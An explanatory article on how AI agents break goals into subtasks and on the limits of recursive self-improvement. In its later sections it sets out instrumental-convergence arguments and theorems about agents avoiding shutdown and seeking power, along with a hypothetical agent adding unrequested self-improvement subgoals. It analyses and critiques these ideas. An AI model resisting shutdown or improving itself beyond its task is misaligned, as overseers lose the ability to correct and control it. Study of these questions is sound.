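# Goal decomposition by general AI systems and the limits of self-improvement

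## What do goal decomposition, bounds and self-improvement mean?

Goal decomposition is the splitting of a goal into smaller and smaller subtasks until a system can carry out each one directly. People do this when they plan a journey or a building. AI systems built on large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can then follow instructions in ordinary language) now do it too, for almost any goal a user types in. Self-improvement means a system's part in producing a better version of itself, or its successor. The two are connected because improving the system that does the work is often a useful subtask. If a system can take that step, it matters what limits people can place on it and how far it would improve without them.

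### One task and its tree

Suppose a company plans to train a language model for $10 million, and an engineer asks an AI agent to cut the cost to $8 million without making the model worse. The agent can write code, start experiments and read the results.

The goal is too broad to act on directly, so the agent splits it into subgoals. One is to find out where the money goes, by running a short stretch of the training and logging how long each chip sits idle. Another is to do less computation, which splits further into removing duplicate text from the training data, storing numbers at lower precision where that does no harm, and looking for a better schedule for how much each training step adjusts the model. The agent can also try to do the same computation faster by rewriting the slowest pieces of code. It also has to check the result by training small models the old way and the new way and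 comparing them on the same tests. The agent stops splitting when it reaches jobs that take a single command or a short program.

Suppose a third of the agent's experiments crash because of a faulty launch script, and it keeps retrying failed ideas because it has no record of them. Fixing the script and adding a record would let it test more ideas on the same budget. So the tree should have another branch for improving the agent and its tools. This branch could include a better launch script, a memory file, new standing instructions and, much more ambitiously, further training of the model the agent runs on. The engineer didn't ask for any of this, but it is in the tree because it helps with the goal above it.

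That makes it a subgoal, something a system pursues because it helps with another goal. The AI theorist Yudkowsky (2001) gave a numerical example in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. If a goal has a desirability of 14.81 and an event has an 83 percent chance of bringing it about, the event has no desirability of its own but inherits 12.29, which is 83 percent of 14.81. In this idealised picture, the agent has no reason to mend its tools once the training bill is low enough.

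The example has real counterparts. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, points to FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two systems that search for new algorithms. Some of these algorithms have been added to the infrastructure used to develop AI. The whole tree in the example could also contribute to self-improvement. If the model with the $10 million bill is meant to replace the model inside the agent, every dollar saved helps to build the agent's successor.

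### Agent, harness, evaluator, gate

A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. Chen and colleagues call it an agent when it runs in a loop, observing the state of the work, choosing an action, observing the result, and repeating until it meets a stopping condition. A general agent is one that accepts goals of any kind.

The harness is everything around the model that turns it into an agent, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and control code. In the example, the launch script and the memory file are part of the harness. The agent can edit them like any other files, which is why Chen and colleagues regard changes to the harness as the most concrete form of an agent rewriting itself. Changing the model takes more work because it requires a training run.

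An evaluator is whatever scores a result or a change, such as a test suite, a proof checker, another model or a person. The proxy score is what the evaluator measures, and the true score is the quality it is meant to measure. The agent in the example tries its savings on small models, so its proxy score is how well those models do. The true score is the quality of the full-size model, which nobody has trained yet. A trick that saves money without harming a small model may harm a large one, lowering the true score while the proxy score still looks fine. "Better" always means better according to some evaluator, and Chen and colleagues trace the characteristic failures of self-improving systems to that dependence.

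A gate uses the evaluator's score to accept or reject a proposed change to a system. A person may operate the gate by reviewing every change. Alternatively, changes may be selected automatically by score while people audit the outcomes and control what goes into use. Nearly all the work in the survey by Chen and colleagues takes this approach. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its own changes with no human review. One project can mix these arrangements. For example, the engineer might let a new launch script go live as soon as it passes its tests, but insist on approving any retraining of the agent's model.

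### Four kinds of bound

A bound is a limit that somebody fixes in advance. It can apply to the task, resources, the rate of change or capability, and a system can easily have one of these bounds without the others.

| Bound on | What it might be in the example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Work only on this model's training cost, and stop when the estimated bill reaches $8 million | The means. Unless the rule mentions the agent's own tools, improving them still counts as part of the job |
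| Resources | $200,000 of computing time and two weeks | How much the agent gets out of them. A cheap change can have a large effect |
| Rate of change | At most one change a day to the agent's own harness | Where a long run of small changes ends up |
| Capability | Halt if any version of the agent passes a set score on a test of AI research skill | Everything below that score, and any ability the test misses |

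An engineer would probably set several of these bounds together, though some are easier to apply than others. The engineer can use a log to count the dollars spent and the changes made in a day, but has to estimate capability with tests, so a ceiling on capability is only as good as the tests.

"Bounded" also has a narrower use in this literature. Chen and colleagues call self-refinement bounded when the system improves against a fixed, external evaluator, and open-ended when it can also change the criteria or the improvement process itself. A fixed evaluator is most like a bound on the task because it defines success, but it does not by itself limit spending, speed or the level the system reaches.

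### Where the ideas come from

Programs that work from goals to subgoals date from the 1950s. *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958) described a program that compared the present state of a problem with the desired one, picked a difference and looked for a method to reduce it. Newell and Simon's group soon proposed applying the program to one of its own parts, the list of differences it worked with. Self-improvement was proposed as a research topic even earlier. *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) recounts that the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, usually taken as the start of AI as a field, listed self-improvement among seven aspects of AI to study.

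The best-known argument comes from the statistician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good argued, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, leaving human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make. Quotations often omit his condition that the machine be "docile enough" to tell people how to keep it under control, which Connolly, Althaus and Skipper include in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*.

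Around 2001, Yudkowsky developed the idea into an engineering approach he called "seed AI", an AI designed for self-understanding, self-improvement and recursive self-improvement. It could start with modest abilities and develop the rest itself. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits Yudkowsky's early work with establishing the meaning of "recursive" as improvement that increases a system's capacity to improve, not just its performance on tasks.

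### Four claims about improvement

Good's argument goes very quickly from a machine that can design a better machine to an intelligence explosion. The premise supports one improvement, perhaps a chain of them, but it does not settle how large the later improvements are, how long each takes, or whether they run out. There are at least four separate claims here: that a system improves itself, that it does so recursively, that the gains accelerate, and that the gains have no ceiling. Evidence for one is often taken as evidence for the rest.

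In the plain sense, a system has improved itself only if the change lasts. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) separates a revision that matters only within one episode of work from an update that the system carries into later ones. An agent that fixes a bug in a piece of training code has done its job well but is no better than before. If it fixes its launch script, every later experiment benefits. The "self" is somewhat vague, and *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) uses this vagueness to challenge current enthusiasm for the idea. The self need not be one program editing its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes improvement across a research system made up of AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computers. On that reading, the engineer and the company's machines are part of what improves, and anyone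 claiming self-improvement should specify how much of the work the people did.

Recursion adds that each version helps to make the next. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, have a compact way of writing a turn of the loop:

Xₖ₊₁ = Iₖ(Xₖ; Fₖ)

Here X is what changes, k counts the versions, F is the feedback, and I is the improver, meaning whatever proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes. If X is only the code that trains the company's model, the improver can stay the same while X improves. But if X includes parts of the improver, such as the instructions by which the agent chooses its experiments, a different improver runs the next turn.

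A system that changes how it improves itself may not get better at improving, and Liu and colleagues stress that gains on tasks do not show that it has. Some definitions of recursive self-improvement require this further ability. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, defines a recursively self-improving system as one that "gets better at getting better" and in theory escapes diminishing returns altogether. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) gives a more testable definition, in which a system must help build a successor that needs less effort for the next improvement of similar size, or gets a bigger improvement from the same budget, and the same must hold for one successor after another. One could test the agent this way by giving its old and new versions the same faulty tool and the same budget, and seeing which repairs the tool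 using less of that budget. These abilities are worth measuring, but Yampolskiy's definition in particular builds the disputed conclusion into the word "recursive". It is clearer to let the word mean only that each version helps to make the next.

In that sense a recursive process can simply peter out. Say the first round of changes to the agent's tools raises the number of experiments it completes in a day by 10 percent of the starting figure. The improved agent makes the next round of changes and adds 5 percent, its successor adds 2.5, and so on, with each gain half the one before. The total is

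10 + 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … = 10 / (1 − ½) = 20.

The agent is 18.75 percent above its starting speed after four rounds and 19.98 percent above it after ten. It never passes 20 percent, even though nobody has imposed a bound. Yampolskiy gives the similar example of an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, applied to its own source code. It might gain 20 percent on the first pass, 3 percent on the second, and nothing after a few more.

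Whether progress accelerates depends on how long each round takes as well as how much the agent gains. If the gains are 10, 5 and 2.5 points as before, but the rounds take eight weeks, two weeks and half a week, each a quarter as long as the last, the agent improves by 1.25 points a week in the first round, 2.5 in the second and 5 in the third. Progress is speeding up, but the total gain still cannot exceed 20 points, and the agent gets arbitrarily close to that limit in under eleven weeks. *From Grind to Grasp* points out that progress can also accelerate over time when each further improvement takes more work, provided the amount of work done per month grows fast enough. AI development may also be roughly at the stage of recursion without self-sustaining acceleration. A back-of-the-envelope calculation in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues,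 2026) suggests that existing feedback loops are too weak for such acceleration, though they appear to be getting stronger.

Improvement can have no ceiling without accelerating. If the gain in each round is 10 divided by the number of the round (10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and so on), every gain is smaller than the last, yet the total has no limit. The total grows very slowly, passing 50 in round 83 and 100 in round 12,367. The first two gains are the same as in the series that stops at 20, so a short record of improvement is weak evidence of where the improvement ends.

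Whether self-improvement has a limit also depends on what is measured. Training costs cannot fall below zero, so an agent can save only so much on them however capable it becomes, whereas general ability has no such obvious limit. In Hall's thought experiment, people build an AI equal to themselves. That AI could then build another at the same level, but this does not imply that either could keep improving without limit. Chen and colleagues also distinguish "recursively self-improving" from "unboundedly self-improving". They cite a formal result in which a system that only revises itself internally, without new outside information, stays within the class of computations it started in. The result depends on its modelling assumptions, and it leaves a good deal of room for improvement within that class.

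## How does an AI split a goal into subtasks, and how far does the method reach?

The agent in the training-cost example had a tree of subtasks to work through. Early planning programs built such trees from rules that people wrote for each subject. Today's agents get them from a language model, so they can start on almost any goal, but completing the subtasks they choose isn't guaranteed to achieve that goal.

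### From rules to language models

Newell and Simon's difference-reducing program of the 1950s used a method called means-ends analysis. Once the program has picked a difference, it looks up an operator, an action that reduces differences of that kind. If the operator can't be used yet, meeting its conditions becomes a new goal, and the program repeats the process for that goal. In the training example, the difference is $2 million. Removing duplicate text would reduce it, but this requires a list of the duplicates. No list exists, so making one becomes a subgoal. The program works backwards in this way until it reaches an action it can take immediately.

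A person has to write the table that connects differences with operators. The method can also loop, because an action that removes one difference may bring back another. For example, storing numbers at lower precision cuts the cost of training but may make the model worse, and repairing the damage may raise the cost again.

Hierarchical task networks start from recipes instead. *Hierarchical Planning in the IPC* (2019) distinguishes primitive tasks, which are single actions, from abstract tasks, which the planner has to break down. A method is a recipe that replaces an abstract task with a network of smaller tasks, and it may leave part of their order unspecified. A method for "test a saving" might be to train one small model the old way, train another the new way, and compare them. The training runs can happen in either order, but the comparison has to come last. The planner keeps replacing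 abstract tasks until only actions remain and it has found an order in which all of them can run. It often has several methods to choose from, as in an example from *A Structural Complexity Analysis of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (2024), where an agent can climb the stairs or take the elevator. If one choice doesn't lead to a workable plan, the planner can go back and try the other.

A language model can split a goal into subtasks without a library of recipes, because it has learned from text how people do a huge range of jobs. It can write a plausible list of subtasks even for a goal that no programmer foresaw. In a common arrangement, a planner agent writes a plan, gives each worker agent a subtask with instructions and background, and checks the results. If a result fails a test or looks wrong, the planner can return it, split the subtask further or change the plan. *How we built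 our multi-agent research system* describes a product of this kind from Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models. A lead agent plans a piece of research and then creates other agents that search for information in parallel.

Some teams of agents have no planner. In an early prototype at Anthropic, each agent chose its own work, usually the "next most obvious" problem, and locked the task so that other agents left it alone. An agent stuck on a bug would often keep a list of failed approaches and remaining tasks. The developer put most of the effort into the agents' working environment, because this setup is useful only if the agents can tell how to make progress.

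It is also hard to know how finely to split a goal. *Practical Considerations for Agentic LLM Systems* (2024) cautions that the smallest subtasks are not always the best, and recommends experiments to find how far to combine them. Each handover takes time, and a worker may not receive a fact that the planner had.

### Can "arbitrary" be literal?

An agent can accept any goal, but no planner can achieve every goal. For hierarchical task networks in their general form, no algorithm can even determine in every case whether a plan exists, however long it runs. *Hierarchical Planning in the IPC* reports that Erol, Hendler and Nau proved this problem undecidable in 1996.

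The difficulty comes from combining recursion with subtasks whose order is not fixed. A method may contain the task it replaces, so the tree of subtasks can keep growing. If the order is not fixed, two growing tasks can interleave their actions, and each behaves like a grammar that produces endlessly many sentences. Deciding whether a plan exists can then be equivalent to deciding whether two grammars ever produce the same sentence, which no algorithm can do in all cases.

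*An Overview of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (2014) and *Introduction to AI Planning* (2024) describe restrictions on the networks that make the problem decidable. A planner can always determine whether a plan exists if every method puts its tasks in a fixed sequence, or if tasks can only break down to a finite depth, but it may take far too long. With fixed sequences and no variables, the problem is EXPTIME-complete, so the running time of any algorithm grows exponentially with the size of the problem in the worst case. The problem is NP-hard even when the networks contain only primitive tasks, which can't be broken down further, so nobody knows a fast algorithm that works for all of them.

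Sometimes the length of the plan is the obstacle. In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks has 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so 10 disks take 1,023 moves and 20 disks take 1,048,575. The monks in the puzzle's legend move 64 disks, which would take about 585 billion years at one move per second.

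These theorems rule out a planner that is right on every problem. They imply much less about the goals people actually set, most of which resemble jobs that somebody has done before. An agent can also give up when its budget runs out, ask the user a question, or start with a rough plan and repair it along the way. If it limits the depth of its tree, it always finishes planning, but it misses any plan that lies deeper. Mathematics has a similar gap between theory and practice. No algorithm can decide for every mathematical statement whether it has a proof, yet mathematicians prove theorems all the time, and AI systems now do too.

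### The arithmetic of error

A good plan can still fail in execution. If a task has s steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability pˢ. When p is 99 percent, a 100-step task succeeds 37 percent of the time, and a 1,000-step task succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts.

Voting helps a great deal. If three agents try each step and the majority wins, the step fails only when at least two of them are wrong. Its chance of success is

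p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 0.9997,

and a thousand such steps succeed 74 percent of the time. This assumes that the agents make their mistakes independently, and copies of one model may not. Suppose instead that on one step in 1,000 every copy gives the same wrong answer, while the other mistakes remain independent and the overall error rate is still 1 percent. The 74 percent falls to 29. Adding more voters cannot lift it above 37 percent, because that is the chance that a thousand steps include none of the bad ones. If all the errors are shared, voting achieves nothing.

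A reliable checker is better than a vote because it can identify a correct answer even if only one of the tries is right.

| Treatment of each step (99% success per try) | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One try | 37% | 0.004% | Practically zero |
| Majority of three independent tries | 97% | 74% | Practically zero |
| Majority of three, all wrong together on one step in 1,000 | 88% | 29% | Practically zero |
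| Perfect checker, up to three independent tries | 99.99% | 99.9% | 37% |

Real work is often more forgiving than this, since an agent may notice and fix an early mistake, and some mistakes do no harm. But a checker can also miss a mistake, and the agent then builds on a bad result without knowing it.

### A million steps without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested this arithmetic on the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi, using a system called MAKER. In earlier experiments, leading models working alone usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks but failed almost completely with more.

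MAKER gives each agent a single move to make. The agent sees the current position, the previous move and a general strategy, and returns the next move and the position that results. Several agents answer the same question, and voting continues until one answer is k votes ahead. If an agent is right with probability p and there is only one rival answer, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

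If each vote is right 99 percent of the time, requiring the winning answer to lead by three votes gives a 36 percent chance of getting a million steps right, and requiring a lead of four raises that to 99 percent. The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so long tasks need few extra votes per step. The method works only if each vote is right more than half the time, because below that voting favours the wrong answer.

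The same mathematics explains why the pieces are so small. If each agent had to make a run of moves, its vote would count only if every move were right. Assuming 99 percent success per move and the same lead, Meyerson and colleagues' formula puts the cost of using 100-move runs at about 2.7 times that of using single moves, and the cost of using 1,000-move runs at about 23,000 times.

The experiment used GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, with a lead of three votes, and completed more than a million moves without an error. Meyerson and colleagues also discarded responses that were very long or in the wrong format, because both problems tended to accompany confused reasoning. This made little difference to the average error rate but reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. Such shared errors occurred more often than chance would predict, and one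 step needed 18 rounds of voting.

The demonstration is impressive as execution, but it does not test planning, because people had defined the steps and every agent's instructions included the winning strategy. A short computer program can also solve the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this, and they leave open whether there are important problems that nobody can feasibly break into such steps. In a preliminary experiment, they had agents split up multiplications of large numbers and vote on how to do it. The results were promising, but multiplication has an exact answer and a well-known way to divide the work.

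### How long a task can an agent finish?

For tasks whose steps nobody has marked out in advance, the best-known measure is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how this nonprofit evaluator calculates it. Skilled professionals attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and the average time of those who succeed becomes the task's length. METR estimates the length of some tasks by other means. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

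P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where t is the human time, b sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50 percent time horizon, the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. A 12-hour horizon does not mean that the agent works for 12 hours. It usually finishes several times faster than a person, when it finishes at all.

The measurements also suggest that agents' errors are far from independent. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its failures had been random, it would have succeeded about half the time on nearly every task. Asking it again and taking a vote would not have helped on the third that it always failed.

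METR (2026) estimated in January that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and that of Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about 12 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March thought this was much too low.

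The 12-hour figure is very uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The best models failed so few of the tasks that the results could barely distinguish one strong model from another. In May METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November, and the rest of its title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

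Two reanalyses from autumn 2026 suggest that the trend is more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. But a consistent error as large as the differences between the human testers would put the horizons off by a factor of 2.3. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and appear as equal steps on the usual chart.

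### Work whose parts depend on each other

A common objection is that much expert work does not divide neatly, because each part depends on knowledge of the others. Someone who debugs a complicated system learns from each fix where to look next, and a newcomer who takes over halfway has to learn it all again. This dependence also limits how much time a large team can save. If 20 hours of a 100-hour job have to happen in sequence, no number of workers can finish it in less than 20 hours.

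METR's tests of AI agents leave out work that people could trivially split into independent pieces, so a thousand separate one-hour problems do not count as a thousand-hour task. An agent that completes a task of several hours has therefore handled some dependence between its parts, perhaps by doing them in order and using the earlier results. But the tasks are self-contained, and METR compares them to work for a new employee or a freelancer, not for someone who has known a project for years. The agents it tested also did worse on messier tasks.

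Large teams of agents are a harder test. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers if n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in 1995. The agents had to write out a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Several early attempts failed much as one would expect if the objection were right. The agents made some progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively.

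They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that researchers at DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University laboratory, built with colleagues. It keeps one shared graph that links each statement to the smaller statements it depends on. Any agent can split a statement, and the others can see which pieces are ready to prove. Dozens of agents finished in 11 days and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems, with a researcher occasionally telling them what to do next. The agents could keep the context they needed in a common record instead of each remembering everything. This is easier in mathematics than in most work, because a precise statement and its definitions contain nearly everything an agent needs to prove it.

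Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes a second run without Prove2Me or a researcher giving directions. One lead agent split up the work for 999 helpers, which used an ordinary database to claim tasks, share notes and record what they had finished. They completed the proof in 28.7 hours, using a third as many output tokens (the word fragments that a model writes) as the first run, and the proof was a seventh as long. However, their instructions listed the theorem and 59 milestones, along with a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 lemmas that the first project had already proved, so the agents did not have to find the main stages themselves. The run is good evidence that a team can divide and coordinate work once it has been given the main stages.

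The Navier–Stokes problem had no known route to a solution. The question is whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time, even when the motion starts smoothly. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives a proof that they can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. A group of about 10,000 agents reached the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started, and writing and checking it in Lean took another 17 hours.

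OpenAI's staff made several of the large decisions. They gave groups of agents different versions of the problem, some to prove and others to disprove. When nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the staff moved agents over from other projects and gave them that solution. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect each group's most useful insights and pass them to the others, including the group that succeeded. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* accurately describes the agents as both autonomous and working under the mathematicians' direction.

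The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages on the problem, so their subtasks were not isolated. That is about 270 messages for each of the 10,000 agents, or roughly three an hour each. Much of the benefit of such a large team may have come from trying many approaches at once rather than dividing one approach into many parts. More attempts raise the chance that at least one succeeds. If each of 100 independent attempts has a 1 percent chance of success, that chance is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 percent. The team can use a successful attempt only if it can recognise it as one, which Lean makes possible for proofs.

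The objection is therefore right that the parts of expert work need shared context, but this need has not stopped large teams of agents from working where they can keep a good record and check results easily. The objection is stronger where they can't. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, with well-defined requests and responses. They have trouble when they must deal with one another as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy, as people in many organisations do.

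Agents also struggle to judge results. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November update, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's researchers scored them and found none useful. It also reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Agents already complete many smaller tasks in AI research, but choosing a new direction for that research depends on similar judgement. An agent can easily list subtasks for such work, but it cannot yet reliably tell which results are good enough to build on.

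## Why would a system adopt subgoals nobody asked for, including improving itself?

The engineer in the training-cost example asked only for a smaller bill, but the agent also planned repairs to its own tools. One explanation is that some subgoals help with almost any goal, so a capable planner tends to adopt them whatever people ask it to do. This idea, known as instrumental convergence, is the usual reason for expecting AI systems to improve themselves unprompted. It is also a basis for predictions that they will resist shutdown or seek power over people. The strength of the effect depends on the goal, how much work is left, and what the system would risk by changing itself.

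### Useful for almost any goal

Whether an agent's goal is to cure a disease or to make paper clips, it will usually do better if it keeps running, keeps the same goal, gets more money and computing power, and becomes more capable. For example, an agent can't make paper clips after it has been switched off, so its goal alone gives it a reason to avoid shutdown. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this argument in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it its standard form in 2012.

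Bostrom claims that certain things raise the chance of success for a wide range of goals and situations, and that many intelligent agents will therefore probably pursue them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts the first claim but denies that the second follows from it. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with no risk of getting caught, because other people's welfare, fairness and the law matter too. Predictions of catastrophe need a still stronger claim, that agents will pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. An agent that mends its launch script is evidence that useful subgoals arise, but it is very weak evidence for this stronger claim.

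### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, put part of the argument into mathematics. Their agent lives in a world with a finite number of states. Its actions move it from one state to another, each state carries a reward, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 sets how much future rewards count. They define the power of a state s as how well the agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

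POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)].

V\* is the highest total reward the agent can obtain starting from s, with later rewards discounted. R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the agent can no longer affect, and E is the average over reward functions. The factor in front keeps power from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a shutdown state has a power of 1/2, because the agent receives the same reward from then on and that reward averages 1/2. A state that lets the agent choose between two places to stay has a power of 2/3, because the agent can choose the larger of two rewards, which averages 2/3.

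The main proof works by swapping rewards. Suppose one action leads to a region of states that, after relabelling, offers everything a smaller region offers and more. If a reward function makes the smaller region better, swapping the rewards of the matching states makes the larger region better. Every reward function that favours the smaller region therefore has a partner that favours the larger one, so at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favour the larger region as the smaller one. Shutdown is a single state with no way out, so an agent that maximises its long-run average reward does best by avoiding shutdown under at least half of the rearrangements.

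*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) strengthens this result. In one example world, the agent can stay forever in any of four states, one of which is shutdown. There the share rises to at least three-quarters, because the highest of the four rewards lands on shutdown in only a quarter of the rearrangements. In the video game Pac-Man, where staying alive keeps thousands of outcomes open, dying immediately might be best for only one reward function in a million.

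These theorems describe optimal behaviour in small, fully visible worlds, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that trained systems are rarely optimal. In the theorems, "most" means most rearrangements of the rewards, all weighted equally, whereas designers try to choose good rewards. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that far-sighted agents would gather resources at other agents' expense.

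Thorstad uses a thought experiment to challenge the counting of states. It replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Either designers then have an easy way to make agents harmless, or a sensible agent would treat all those states as much the same, in which case we can learn little about shutdown by counting states either. The objection is good because the number of states depends on how someone chose to set up the model.

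The theorems apply to self-improvement only if the improved agent can still reach everything it could reach before, and more. That is often roughly true, but an upgrade uses up time and might change what the agent pursues.

### Random desires and real tasks

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also starts from ignorance about an agent's goals, but uses the ordinary theory of rational choice. If an agent's desires are picked by chance, a rational agent is biased towards choices that leave less to luck, preserve those desires, and leave more choices for later. Self-improvement and resource acquisition are on the usual list of convergent subgoals but are not among these three biases. The biases can also conflict, and for one decision a reader described, Gallow had "no idea which of these biases will win out".

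One objection is that comparing plans in pairs can hide convergence. If nine out of ten plans begin with an upgrade and each plan is equally likely to be the best, neither plan in any pair has an advantage, yet the best plan begins with an upgrade nine times out of ten. Gallow has told critics that the paper's theory of rationality is standard and that they should object instead to how it distributes probability over desires. Critics should then say what distribution they would use.

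Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is a convergent subgoal, but argues that it may have little predictive value, because one often cannot tell which option gives an agent more power without knowing the agent's goals. The claim is more predictive for an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. Today's agents are not in that position, but people know a good deal about the tasks they give them. The amount of work left in a task, for example, does much to determine whether self-improvement is worthwhile.

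### When self-improvement pays

Suppose an agent has W hours of work left at its present speed. It could first spend c hours on an improvement that makes it g times faster. The remaining work would then take W/g hours, so the improvement saves time only if

c + W/g < W, which means g > W/(W − c).

If c is at least as large as W, no speed-up is enough, because the agent could have finished the job in the time it spent on the improvement. For an improvement that takes 10 hours, the condition gives these thresholds:

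| Work left | Speed-up needed to save time |
|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | 1% |
| 100 hours | 11% |
| 50 hours | 25% |
| 20 hours | Twice as fast |
| 12 hours | Six times as fast |
| 10 hours or less | No speed-up is enough |

The same threshold applies to an agent that has a fixed number of hours, W, and must get as much done as possible. It would do g(W − c) hours' worth of work with the improvement and W without it.

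Improvements can also fail. If an agent has W hours of work left, and an attempt that takes c hours would multiply its speed by g with probability q and otherwise waste the time, the attempt is worth making only if c is less than qW(1 − 1/g). With 100 hours of work left, a 10-hour attempt to double the agent's speed is worthwhile if it has more than a 20 percent chance of working. With 12 hours left, a 10-hour attempt would need more than an 83 percent chance, even if success made the rest of the job instantaneous.

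An agent that follows this rule may improve itself several times and then stop. Suppose it has 100 hours of work and can double its speed any number of times, with each doubling taking 10 hours. One doubling cuts the total time to 60 hours, two cut it to 45 and three to 42.5, but a fourth would raise it to 46.25. If each doubling also halves the time the next one takes, the totals are 60, 40, 30 and 25 hours, and they keep falling towards 20 for as long as further doublings are possible. Even a finite task can therefore justify a long chain of improvements if the agent also gets faster at improving itself.

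The incentive is weaker for short tasks with a definite end than for open-ended goals. If the engineer asks for a bill of $8 million, the work ends when the agent reaches that figure. If the engineer asks for the lowest bill possible, there may always be more to try, and the threshold falls towards zero as the remaining work grows. Some of the designs in the next section weaken the incentive by shortening the agent's planning horizon.

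W should include all the work the agent is trying to advance, which may be more than its own task. An agent with a five-hour task saves no time by spending 10 hours on an improvement. But a thousand such agents have 5,000 hours of work between them, so if they can all use the improvement, a speed-up of 0.2 percent recovers the 10 hours. The formula also assumes that the agent could finish the job without improving. If it can't, carrying on as before achieves nothing, so even spending a very long time on improvement may look worthwhile.

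### Salib's argument that an AI would hold back

The formula leaves out the possibility that the improved agent will have different goals. Salib (2024) bases a counterargument on this in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*. People have reason to fear a more capable AI with different goals, and an AI considering a more capable successor has the same reason to fear it.

In Salib's example, an AI that makes paper clips builds a better AI and copies its own objective into it. That objective credits each AI only for the clips it makes itself, so the two become rivals for steel, and the new one is stronger. Salib argues that an AI that changes its own code faces the same problem, because the changed version may also develop aims that the original didn't intend.

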